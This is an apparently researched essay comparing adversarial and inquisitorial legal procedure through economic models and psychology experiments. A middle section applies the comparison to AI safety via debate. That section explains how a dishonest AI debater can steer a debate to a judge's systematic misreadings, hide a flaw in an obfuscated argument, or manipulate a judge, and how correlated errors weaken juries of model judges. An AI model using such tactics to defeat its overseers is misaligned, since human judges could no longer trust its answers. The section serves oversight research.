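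The second condition is much harder to satisfy. A party cannot correct a misleading account without access to the facts, and many of the British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted on the evidence of its own accounting system lacked that access. As for forgery, Vaccari (2023) notes that the judge can rely on well-informed parties in this way when the consequences of misreporting are severe enough to rule it out. The penalties for perjury discourage lying in court but plainly do not eliminate it.

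The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Under the theorem, a judge decides as well as he would with all the evidence, but some judges would decide badly even then. Plato's children satisfy the condition in a perverse way, because they could hear every fact about the doctor and still wrongly convict him.

### A jury that is both naive and biased

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil case in which the parties pay to produce statistical evidence and then present only some of it. The jury has a prior bias and naively treats the selected evidence as a random sample. Froeb and Kobayashi find that the jury still reaches the full-information decision, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

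An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A jury has to divide $125,000 between a plaintiff (the person suing) and a defendant. Each search costs $1,000 and turns up one fact, which favors the defendant with probability 0.6 and the plaintiff with probability 0.4. Each party shows only the facts that help it. The jury counts the facts on each side and divides the money in the same proportion.

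A helpful fact costs the defendant an average of $1,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $1,667, and costs the plaintiff $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500. Let the defendant show *x* facts and the plaintiff *y*. An extra fact gains the defendant about $125,000 × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² and the plaintiff about $125,000 × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*)². Each party keeps searching until the gain from an extra fact equals its cost. Dividing one party's condition by the other's gives *x* ÷ *y* = 0.6 ÷ 0.4, and solving for the amounts gives 18 facts from the defendant and 12 from the plaintiff. The jury divides the money 60 to 40, as it would have done after seeing a fair sample. Both parties have hidden many facts, but the one with the better case finds helpful facts more cheaply and so shows more of them.

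If the jury has a prior bias and behaves as if it had already heard five facts for the plaintiff, the plaintiff has less reason to search, so it substitutes the bias for evidence and now shows only seven facts. The defendant still shows 18. The jury adds its imaginary five to the plaintiff's seven and again divides the money 60 to 40.

If the bias is worth 15 facts, the plaintiff produces no evidence, and the defendant shows between 18 and 19 facts but gets only about 55 per cent of the money. The result holds only if both parties produce evidence, because the favored side can save money by searching less but cannot show fewer than zero facts.

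Weighting bias works differently from prior bias. If the jury has no prior bias but counts each defence fact as half a fact, the defendant's share falls to about 43 per cent. Raising the stakes to $250,000 makes both parties show twice as many facts but leaves the shares unchanged. A defendant who has to pay twice as much for each search also gets about 43 per cent, even when the jury is unbiased.

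Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics may have overstated the case against juries based on jurors' biases and rules of thumb. Their model supports this conclusion for jurors who start with biased beliefs, which is how they define bias. It provides much less support for the conclusion when jurors trust the wrong kind of witness.

### Twenty facts before four judges

Bayes' rule gives the same lesson without any assumptions about what the parties spend. The number by which an independent fact multiplies the judge's odds is called its likelihood ratio, so the rule in odds form is:

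final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of fact 1 × likelihood ratio of fact 2 × … × likelihood ratio of the last fact

Suppose a case has twenty independent facts, each twice as probable if the side it favors is right. Twelve favor the defendant and eight favor the plaintiff. A fair judge who starts at even odds and hears all twenty ends at 2¹² ÷ 2⁸, or 16 to 1, for the defendant. The table gives the odds in the defendant's favor for this judge and for three worse situations, both for this record and for one twice as long with the same proportions.

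| Situation | After 20 facts | After 40 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair judge, complete record | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| Judge starts 9 to 1 against the defendant | 16 to 9 | 256 to 9 |
| Judge starts even but counts each defence fact as 1.5 | about 0.51 to 1 | about 0.26 to 1 |
| Fair judge, but the defence finds only half its facts | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 |

The judge who starts at 9 to 1 against the defendant is severely biased, but after twenty facts he favors the defendant, and after forty his odds are about 28 to 1 in the defendant's favor. This happens because his bias enters the calculation only once, while the evidence keeps accumulating.

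The judge who undervalues defence facts starts with no prejudice about the case. He multiplies the odds for the defence by 1.5 for each of its twelve facts and divides them by 2 for each of the plaintiff's eight. That leaves odds of about 0.51 to 1, so he finds for the plaintiff. The longer record makes him more confident of the wrong answer. On this record, he reaches the wrong verdict whenever he counts a defence fact as less than about 1.59 instead of 2.

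If he undervalued the plaintiff's facts equally, counting each of the twenty facts as 1.5, he would end at about 5 to 1 for the defendant. Pure scepticism of this kind makes a judge who starts at even odds less confident but doesn't change his decision. It also makes prior bias harder to overcome. A judge who discounts every fact this way and starts at 9 to 1 against the defendant still finds for the plaintiff after twenty facts, and needs a longer record to change his mind.

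There is nothing wrong with the judge in the table's last row, but the defence has found only six of its twelve facts and the plaintiff has found all eight, so the record he hears favors the plaintiff 4 to 1. A longer case doesn't help if the defence still finds only half of its facts. A judge who had learned from Milgrom to treat silence as a sign of concealment might do even worse, because he could assume the defence was hiding the facts it had failed to find.

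More evidence therefore corrects prior bias, but not weighting bias or unequal search. The calculation also assumes that the facts are independent. If ten police officers have copied the same notebook, their ten statements provide little more evidence than one, and a judge who treats them as independent will quickly become overconfident.

### Extreme evidence and extreme readings

Even when both parties search equally well, each presents its best evidence rather than its typical evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court that uses the difference between each party's most favorable piece of evidence. Their idealized inquisitorial court averages a sample. The parties have better information while the inquisitor is neutral, and neither procedure does better in all circumstances.

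The distribution of the evidence may affect how accurate a court's award is. If five honest valuations of a damaged house come to $10,000, $11,000, $12,000, $13,000 and $40,000, their average is $17,200. A court that hears only the lowest and the highest and splits the difference awards $25,000. Splitting the difference avoids this error when the valuations are spread evenly around the true figure.

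Parties can also agree about the evidence and argue about what it means. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that chooses between two interpretations of the evidence, one constructed by each party. The court's decisions favor the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. A court that splits the difference between a sensible interpretation and an outrageous one would make a similar mistake. The bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows, or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation is more likely. This is more hopeful than the case of the judge who undervalues defence facts, because this court is only bad at comparing the two interpretations, and more evidence makes the comparison easier.

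### Why two advocates may search harder than one official

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason why hiring one neutral investigator to gather all the evidence, instead of two partisans, may work badly. Often nobody can observe how hard an investigator has searched, so his reward has to depend on the decision that follows his report.

A hypothetical town is deciding whether to expand its hospital, close it, or leave it alone. It will leave the hospital alone if it gets good evidence for both changes or for neither. The town pays an investigator a bonus if his report leads to a change. He can look for reasons to expand, reasons to close, or both. Each search costs him $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

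If he searches for evidence on only one side, he earns the bonus with probability 0.4. If he searches on both sides, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, and the probability of that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search raises his chances by only 8 percentage points, because a second success would cancel the first. The town must therefore offer a bonus of $12,500 to make the second search worthwhile for him, and will pay $6,000 on average. Even then, if he finds evidence on both sides, he gains by hiding the evidence for one of them.

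If the town hires two advocates instead, and pays each of them only when his own side wins, each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make each of them search, and the town pays about $2,000 in all. It gets the same two searches for a third of the price. (These figures are invented too. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to make both.)

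The argument depends heavily on pay being tied to results. A neutral official may do perfectly well if a supervisor can check the file and reward thoroughness directly, or if the official takes pride in being thorough. The Adams experiment with law students only partly supports the theory, since partisans searched more than neutral investigators only when most of the facts went against their client.

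*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1996) gives another argument for partisans, based on what a judge can infer from who stays silent. It compares an arbitrator who investigates for himself with one who listens to two interested parties. Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. In the 1997 version, he notes that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of improvements in the arbitrator's own information.

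A simplified case shows how a party's silence can help an arbitrator. A builder and a homeowner disagree about who caused a leak, and each is equally likely to be right. The builder can prove the truth 90 per cent of the time and the homeowner 10 per cent of the time. An arbitrator who investigates for himself learns the truth half the time, the average for the two parties, and otherwise guesses, so he is right in 75 per cent of cases.

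If he listens to the parties instead, he can rule against the builder unless the builder proves his case. When the builder is in the right, he proves it 90 per cent of the time. When the homeowner is in the right, the homeowner always wins, with or without proof. The arbitrator is therefore right in 95 per cent of cases. In legal terms, this rule places the burden of proof on the party with better access to the facts. But the arbitrator has to know which party that is. In this simplified case, the advantage also disappears if the two parties are equally well informed, because the arbitrator then learns nothing when both are silent.

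### Tests that one side chooses

Sometimes neither party knows the answer, and each decides which investigation to commission. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models several parties who choose their tests publicly, see the results privately and then send messages that the judge can verify. Each party can choose any test, including one whose results depend in any way on the results of the other parties' tests. In this model, more competition tends to increase the information revealed.

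To see why that freedom matters, suppose that 25 of a hundred suspects are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor picks a test that flags all 25 guilty suspects and 25 of the innocent ones. Each flagged suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all fifty. The prosecutor has won twice as many convictions as there are guilty suspects, without lying. If the defence can commission a second test that separates the guilty from the innocent among the fifty, it gains by doing so, because the judge then acquits 25 of them. But if the first test used up the blood sample, or the only laboratory works for the police, the defence cannot get a second test, even though it would gain from one.

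*Competition in Persuasion* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on this kind of situation. Two senders together revealed more than one did, and the receiver earned more. The first of the two senders also made less use of a noisy device for sending information. Competition still did not produce full information, so the theory seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly but overstate its size.

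### Tullock's objection

Gordon Tullock, an economist best known for his work on lobbying, thought most of this effort was wasted. According to Zywicki's *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, he asked readers to assume that each side in an American case provides 45 per cent of the resources and the government 10 per cent. One side is in the wrong, so 55 per cent of the resources work towards the correct result and 45 per cent against it. Under an inquisitorial procedure in which the government provides 90 per cent and each party 5 per cent, the split is 95 to 5. Tullock expected the inquisitorial procedure to be more accurate, though he admitted that his view of European courts was "not an estimate based on real data."

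Tullock also compared litigation to an arms race. Any spending that improves one litigant's chances reduces his opponent's chances by the same amount, so the opponent spends more in reply. He predicted that the costs of a dispute would grow until they roughly equalled the amount at stake. He described American justice as capricious at best and a lottery at worst.

The $125,000 example supports the complaint about waste. Each party spends $30,000, and together they make sixty searches to show the jury thirty facts. An honest official who made thirty searches and reported everything would give the jury the same picture, on average, for $30,000 in all.

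But the example does not support the lottery, because the parties' efforts offset each other and the jury still divides the money correctly. If the two sides' spending cancels out, the decision depends on what remains, including the facts. To show that courts make more mistakes, Tullock needs cases where the spending does not cancel out, such as when one side is richer or the jury undervalues one side's evidence.

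Tullock's percentages also assume that a dollar spent on the wrong side does as much harm as a dollar spent on the right side does good. Aristotle would have denied this, and it is false in the example, because the party with the weaker case has fewer helpful facts to find. Tullock also counts everything the government spends as working towards the truth. Dewatripont and Tirole's investigator, who stops after one search, and Fuller's conscientious judge, who settles on a theory too early, are both reasons to doubt that.

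Later models treat cost more formally. In *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, Parisi (2000) has litigants choose their spending simultaneously to maximize what they get out of the case, and treats procedure as a continuous scale from adversarial to inquisitorial. The scale fits real courts better than Tullock's contrast between two extremes.

In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) find, contrary to Tullock, that any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial rule. They think the inquisitorial rule may still be better, because it lets the state control all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial rule, a defendant's wealth largely determines how much his side can investigate, which may produce large inequalities and raise social costs. Public money for defence investigators would make investigation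 depend less on wealth without changing who runs the trial, but the state would then have to decide how much investigation to fund for each defendant.

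## Models of debate before a judge who can check only a little

In most of the economists' models, the judge can take in whatever evidence the parties show him. But no judge can do this when the answer depends on a million lines of computer code, or on more possible moves in a game than anyone could examine in a lifetime. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for a judge to decide such questions after checking very little. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. Irving and his colleagues hoped that honest answers would come to win, so that people could use the systems' answers without holding a debate every time.

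"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches, since that would not answer the other's last point. The full case for either place is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters argue as well as possible, one branch is enough, because a debater with a better reply would have used it. Similarly, a novice who cannot assess professional Go moves can still tell who won by counting the score at the end of the game.

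### A false total for 1,024 numbers

An arithmetic example shows how a debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose a list of 1,024 whole numbers between 0 and 100 adds up to 50,000. Alice claims the total is 50,001. The judge has time to look at only one number on the list.

Alice must first state the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 50,001. The true figures add up to 50,000, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob, who can add up the whole list, points out a false one. Alice must split that half in the same way. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, which Alice says is 38. The judge looks at the list, sees 37, and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every split, and the judge would have found her last number correct.

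Doubling the list adds only one halving, so a list of about a million numbers needs twenty. Irving and his co-authors use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. The judge does a little addition at each step and finally checks whether one number is prime.

### What the comparison of NP with PSPACE claims

Computer scientists sort problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. NP contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even if finding the proof would take far too long. One example is whether a school can schedule its classes without clashes, where the proof is a timetable that works. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly. ("Quickly" and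 "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and most computer scientists think that PSPACE is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that can only do quick checks. If a single adviser, Alice, offers it proofs, the program can settle the problems in NP. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, Alice wins when she can make a statement that survives every reply open to him. Further rounds let Alice answer his reply, Bob object to her answer, and so on. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE. So an opponent probably lets the same weak judge settle much harder questions than it could with a single adviser.

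The proof assumes optimal play, in which both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement. It also assumes that the judge is a program whose verdict on the last statement is correct by construction, so the theorem does not cover judges who make mistakes. Irving and his co-authors call the comparison an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

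In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the queries a judge must make to decide a debate, and conclude that even complex tasks may need very few human judgments. That saves expensive human time, but the whole verdict may then depend on one of those judgments.

### Ten places to put the error

Suppose the judge systematically misreads 1 per cent of the numbers, about ten on this list, as one higher than they are. Alice again claims that the total is 50,001. At every split she decides which half will contain the extra one, so she can lead the dispute to a number that the judge misreads. Bob can see where she is leading it, but he can honestly challenge only the half she has misstated. At the end Alice claims that the number is 38. It is 37, but the judge reads it as 38, so Alice wins.

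If she had put the error in a random place, she would have won about one time in a hundred. She wins every time because she chooses the place, so the judge's low average error rate does not protect the result. Random slips by the judge would help her much less, because she could not predict them and the judge could correct most of them by looking again.

Larger questions make this worse. In a list of a million numbers, a judge who misreads 1 per cent gives Alice about 10,000 errors to choose from, and one who misreads only one number in 100,000 still gives her about ten.

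Bob can exploit the same mistakes. If Alice gives the true total, he can dispute it and lead the judge to a misread number, and the judge will conclude that she lied. The only total that survives every challenge is 50,010, which the judge would get by reading the whole list and making all ten mistakes. So optimal debate gives the judge an answer without his reading the whole list, but it is the same answer he would have reached by checking everything. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem about interested parties has the same limit, since it guarantees only the decision that the judge would make with all the evidence.

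### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The 2018 proposal depends on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It holds for the list of numbers when the judge reads correctly, because a false total requires a false sum for at least one half of the list, and Bob can find it by adding.

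*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a judge who updates his beliefs correctly after each fact he hears, but who will listen to only *N* facts from each debater. The debaters know everything about the world and take turns revealing single facts about it. They cannot gain by lying about a fact, because the judge could check it and penalize them. Each debater wants the judge's final belief to be closer to his own answer than to his opponent's.

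Kovařík and Carey prove that the debater with the correct answer wins a debate of *N* rounds if the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, since either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With fewer rounds, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose that a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, that each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and that each debater may reveal one fact. Alice, who correctly says that the lamp is on, reveals that the first switch is up. The judge still puts the chance that the lamp is on at 50 per cent, because the second switch is equally likely to be up or down. Bob then reveals the color of the carpet, which is true but irrelevant, so the judge never learns the position of the second switch. If each debater could have revealed two facts, Alice could have revealed the positions of both.

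### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more serious difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

It can be easier to make a false argument than to refute it. Suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps that look equally plausible, and one is false. Bob must choose one step for the judge to examine. He has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the false one, and otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins. She can do this without knowing where the mistake is. If Bob could win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, he could defeat any long argument, including valid ones.

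*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than constructing the argument did, which is a serious obstacle for any real debater. The theorem about PSPACE avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to solve the problem by changing Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

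Bob no longer has to find the mistake and can instead give each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so he can reject the conclusion while accepting that each step is very probably true. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong in a particular direction, and she cannot do that if she does not know where the mistake is.

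But Bob could say the same about a valid argument with a hundred steps. Alice would then have to convince the judge that some step deserves a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99, and he may not be able to detect so small a difference. The protocol's guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. Under that condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses. A conclusion drawn from many separate measurements may well be stable, but a long chain of deductions in which every step must hold probably isn't, so Alice would need to find a less fragile way to argue for the same conclusion.

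*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol with a similar limit. Bob samples smaller claims that matter enough to the conclusion, without having to know which of them are false. Suppose a conclusion could be wrong only if at least 100 of its 1,000 supporting claims were false. If it were wrong, each random check would have at least a 10 per cent chance of finding a false claim, and 44 checks would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If one false claim were enough to make the conclusion wrong, Bob might need about a thousand checks. The paper also proves that no protocol of this general kind can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

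### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Solving the problem of obfuscated arguments would not correct a judge who misreads numbers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by members of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats good human input as a separate requirement. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda explains that this input may be systematically wrong for reasons such as limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

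Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Before they begin, Bob chooses at most a fraction ε of the questions, and he may replace the judge's answers to those with any answers he likes.

An ε of 1 per cent lets Bob overrule the judge on ten of the 1,024 numbers in the list. If Alice claims a total of 50,001 when the true total is 50,000, an honest Bob corrects the ten numbers that the judge misreads, which leaves no misreading to hide her error. But if she truthfully claims 50,000, a dishonest Bob can defeat her by changing one correct reading, so nobody can establish an exact total under this rule.

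Alice can still establish something weaker, such as that the total is more than 47,000. Even if the judge misreads ten numbers and Bob changes ten others, the total falls by at most 20 × 100, or 2,000, which leaves at least 48,000. Irving shows more generally that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions. She can no longer prove the many true claims that depend on a few particular answers.

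For a large question, Bob could not write out his set of exceptions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and, whenever the judge answers a question, asking the copy whether to overrule the judge. Resetting the copy after each reply keeps it consistent, and testing it on a sample of questions shows whether it overrules the judge too often. But the copy would need to have worked out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't know how much of the guarantee would still hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

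Some computations may not need two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and gives methods by which a single system can prove its results to a weak judge. One method applies when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judge's answers were wrong.

### One per cent of which questions?

Defining ε is harder for real questions than for the list of numbers, where each number counts equally. Somebody has to choose a distribution, which sets how much each possible question counts towards the 1 per cent. Irving considers both a natural distribution, such as the questions that people ordinarily face, and the distribution of questions on which debates end once the debaters have learned to play well.

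Both readings of ε cause trouble. If ε refers to ordinary questions, skilled debaters may lead the judge to strange questions that make up less than 1 per cent of them. Bob's allowance may then cover every question that matters to the debate, which would let him defeat any claim. If ε refers to the questions on which debates end, one can at least identify those questions by watching the debaters. But the judge may be wrong on far more than 1 per cent of them, because a dishonest debater looks for questions that the judge gets wrong.

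Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised a similar worry about Bob's allowance in a comment on Irving's post. In his analogy, the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops. Bob could overrule every answer that is relevant to that program, because those answers make up a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs.

Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε. This would be easy if the correct answers were known. A judge with an error rate of 1 per cent would answer 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that his error rate was lower. But many of the questions people would want to ask the judge have no source of correct answers to compare his with.

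Irving replied that one can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with more time, and then compare the judge's answers with theirs. This requires knowing the distribution, and it would miss any mistake that the experts share with the judge. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". That would find the largest ε at which the system makes progress, but the judge might still make more mistakes than that ε allows for.

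Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. If so, the judge has no fixed error rate to measure. A debater who flatters or confuses the judge may cause new mistakes as well as find existing ones.

### Adding more judges

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata propose juries as a partial remedy for a judge's systematic errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. They also predict that a jury will not help if its members share the same biases.

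To see why, suppose that each judge misreads 1 per cent of the numbers in the list and that the majority decides. Alice can win only at a number that most of the judges misread in the same way. The table gives the average count of such numbers, assuming that all judges who misread a number misread it in the same way.

| Jury | List of 1,024 numbers | List of about a million |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10 | 10,500 |
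| Three judges with independent errors | 0.3 | 310 |
| Five judges with independent errors | 0.01 | 10 |
| Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 | 9.7 | 9,900 |

If the judges err independently, three judges leave Alice nowhere to put her error on about 75% of lists, and five judges leave her nowhere on about 99%. On the longer list, even five judges leave her about ten places, so larger disputes need more judges. But if the judges' errors are strongly correlated, three judges are hardly better than one.

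The correlation of 0.7 is realistic for some juries of language models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries that repeatedly use the same MiniMax model, and above 0.94 for those that use a Qwen3 model, on a standard test of automated judges. Juries that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Estornell and Liu proved that highly correlated errors can make majority voting systematically settle on the wrong answer.

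A low average correlation between judges' errors would not be enough either. Suppose that one question in a thousand, perhaps one involving an optical illusion, fools nearly everybody. The judges' errors may look almost independent on average, but a dishonest debater will try to end the debate on that question. Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of language models, but they acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results concern average performance. Voudouris and his co-authors think it is crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst question that a dishonest debater could reach.

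## Experiments comparing courtroom procedures

Fuller claimed that two advocates keep a judge from settling on a conclusion too early. In 1972, psychologist John Thibaut, law professor Laurens Walker and graduate student Allan Lind tested this claim on college students. The students judged a tavern fight much like the one between Adams and Zemp. The experimenters first read half of them a series of earlier cases, most of which suggested that this kind of violence was unlawful, so those students expected guilt before they heard about the fight.

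All the students then heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting that the defendant had gone too far. In the adversarial version, two people sat at separate tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 facts for one side. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty, sorted into the same two groups.

The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška examined the experiment closely in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). He reports that the number of presenters made no significant difference to students who had not heard the earlier cases. Students who had heard them found the defendant guilty significantly more often when one person read everything than when two people did. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating facts. This fits Fuller's account quite well,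 since a listener who can see a defence table knows that someone will disagree. But a statistically significant difference can be small, so the result doesn't show how much of a judge's bias a second presenter would remove.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest another explanation in their 1977 review of the book that collects Thibaut and Walker's experiments. People expect partisans to slant things and discount what they say, but accept a neutral presenter's facts less critically. If the students had discounted both sides equally, however, their bias should have survived. A judge who starts at 4 to 1 for guilt and hears 25 equally strong facts on each side is still at 4 to 1 afterwards, however little each fact counts. To lose their bias, the students would have had to discount mainly the prosecution's facts, perhaps because biased students were otherwise too ready to believe them.

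### A case with no right answer

With 25 facts on each side, neither verdict was correct, so the experiment could measure how much bias affected the verdict but not how accurate the verdict was. Damaska points out that the students who followed their bias may have been right and those who resisted it wrong. If the earlier cases were a fair sample of tavern fights, it was reasonable to expect guilt, and a procedure that made students forget those cases discarded useful information.

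Damaska also compares the balanced record to a donkey standing between two equal haystacks until something pushes it towards one. Any bias can decide such a case, but most records are less even. Suppose that each fact is only 1.2 times as probable if the side it favors is right. If 30 facts favor the defense and 20 favor the prosecution, together they multiply the odds of innocence by 1.2^10, or about 6.2. That outweighs a bias of 4 to 1 towards guilt, whether one person or two read out the facts. Damaska adds that the difference between the procedures might have disappeared if the experimenters had told the students to convict only when they had no reasonable doubt.

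Even if opposed presentation protects innocent defendants from a judge who expects guilt, it may not reduce the total number of mistakes, because it could also free more guilty defendants.

Damaska's most damaging objection is that the experiment resembled the closing speeches of a trial more than the presentation of evidence. Nobody testified or was cross-examined. The students heard statements that they had no reason to doubt, then decided whether the defendant had acted lawfully. Continental courts also let prosecution and defence argue against each other at the end of a trial, so the experiment gives some support to a practice that both kinds of system already have. It does not show whether lawyers or judges should question the witnesses.

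Later work has relied heavily on the 1972 result, considering how small the experiment was. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022) surveys experiments on how judges decide, leaving out the separate literature on juries. It cites only this experiment for the claim that adversarial procedure makes biased judges less biased.

### Speaking last

Thibaut and Walker's team also varied which side the students heard first, and the side that spoke last had more influence. In a separate study with Andreoli, also from 1972, Walker and Thibaut varied whether the prosecution or the defence went first and whether each side presented its evidence from weakest to strongest or the reverse. According to Diamond and Zeisel, this study supported some of the same conclusions.

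The last speaker's advantage is some evidence against the worry that jurors will have settled on a view of the case before the defence begins, since fixed first impressions should have favoured the first speaker. But this advantage is also a systematic error, because the order of speeches has nothing to do with who is right. Giving the defence the last word may therefore help guilty and innocent defendants alike.

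The last speaker seems to have an advantage when a judge has to piece together ambiguous evidence, but the first speaker may have one when the judge has to choose a number, as in sentencing. Engel notes that a prosecutor who speaks first can name a figure that becomes an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it.

### Where the evened-out record came from

The 1973 experiment examined what evidence reaches the judge by having law students buy facts about the Adams case. Partisans with the weaker case bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral students who found the same mixture of facts bought about 20. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral investigator can stop once he is confident about what happened, while a partisan stops once he thinks he can win.

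The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mixture of facts they had found. The experimenters then paired students who had worked separately, to see what each kind of pair would have sent the judge. The table gives the percentages of facts for and against one party. In the middle column, that party has a partisan lawyer and the other party has a neutral one.

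| Facts found | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan against neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 60 to 40 | 50 to 50 |
| 25 to 75 | 25 to 75 | 33 to 67 | 36 to 64 |
| 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 | 88 to 12 | 64 to 36 |

(The last row for two neutral lawyers and for two partisans is the row above it seen from the other side.)

A partisan lawyer facing a neutral one, roughly the position of a German defence lawyer, gained about ten percentage points regardless of the evidence. When both lawyers were partisan, neither side gained if the evidence was balanced, and the weaker side gained if it was not. A prosecutor with a weak case would therefore gain as much as a defendant with one.

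The weaker side's extra searching largely explains the skew in the evidence. When they faced a partisan opponent, students with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favorable. Students with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them favorable. If each side had shown the judge only its favorable facts, 35 per cent of the record would have favored the weaker side, close to the 36 per cent that the experimenters measured. If both sides had bought the same number of facts, the split would have stayed at 25 to 75.

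The law students' behavior matters for Froeb and Kobayashi's result about naive juries. In the $125,000 example, the jury sees the right proportions because both parties make thirty searches. But the students with the weaker case kept searching while those with the stronger case searched less, so a jury that simply counted facts would have underrated the stronger case.

### Truer, or only more even?

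The neutral pairs gave the judge a more accurate picture of the investigation's findings than the partisan pairs did. The argument for the partisan pairs, that the first facts may be unrepresentative by chance, is weaker than it seems.

If an investigator finds twenty facts, five for Adams and fifteen against, the full evidence may still be evenly balanced, but chance produces this exact split in only about 1.5 per cent of such cases. It produces the split in about 20 per cent of cases where the full evidence runs 25 to 75 against Adams. If the two kinds of case are equally common, about 93 per cent of these splits come from the second kind. In those cases, moving the record towards an even balance gives a less accurate picture of the full evidence.

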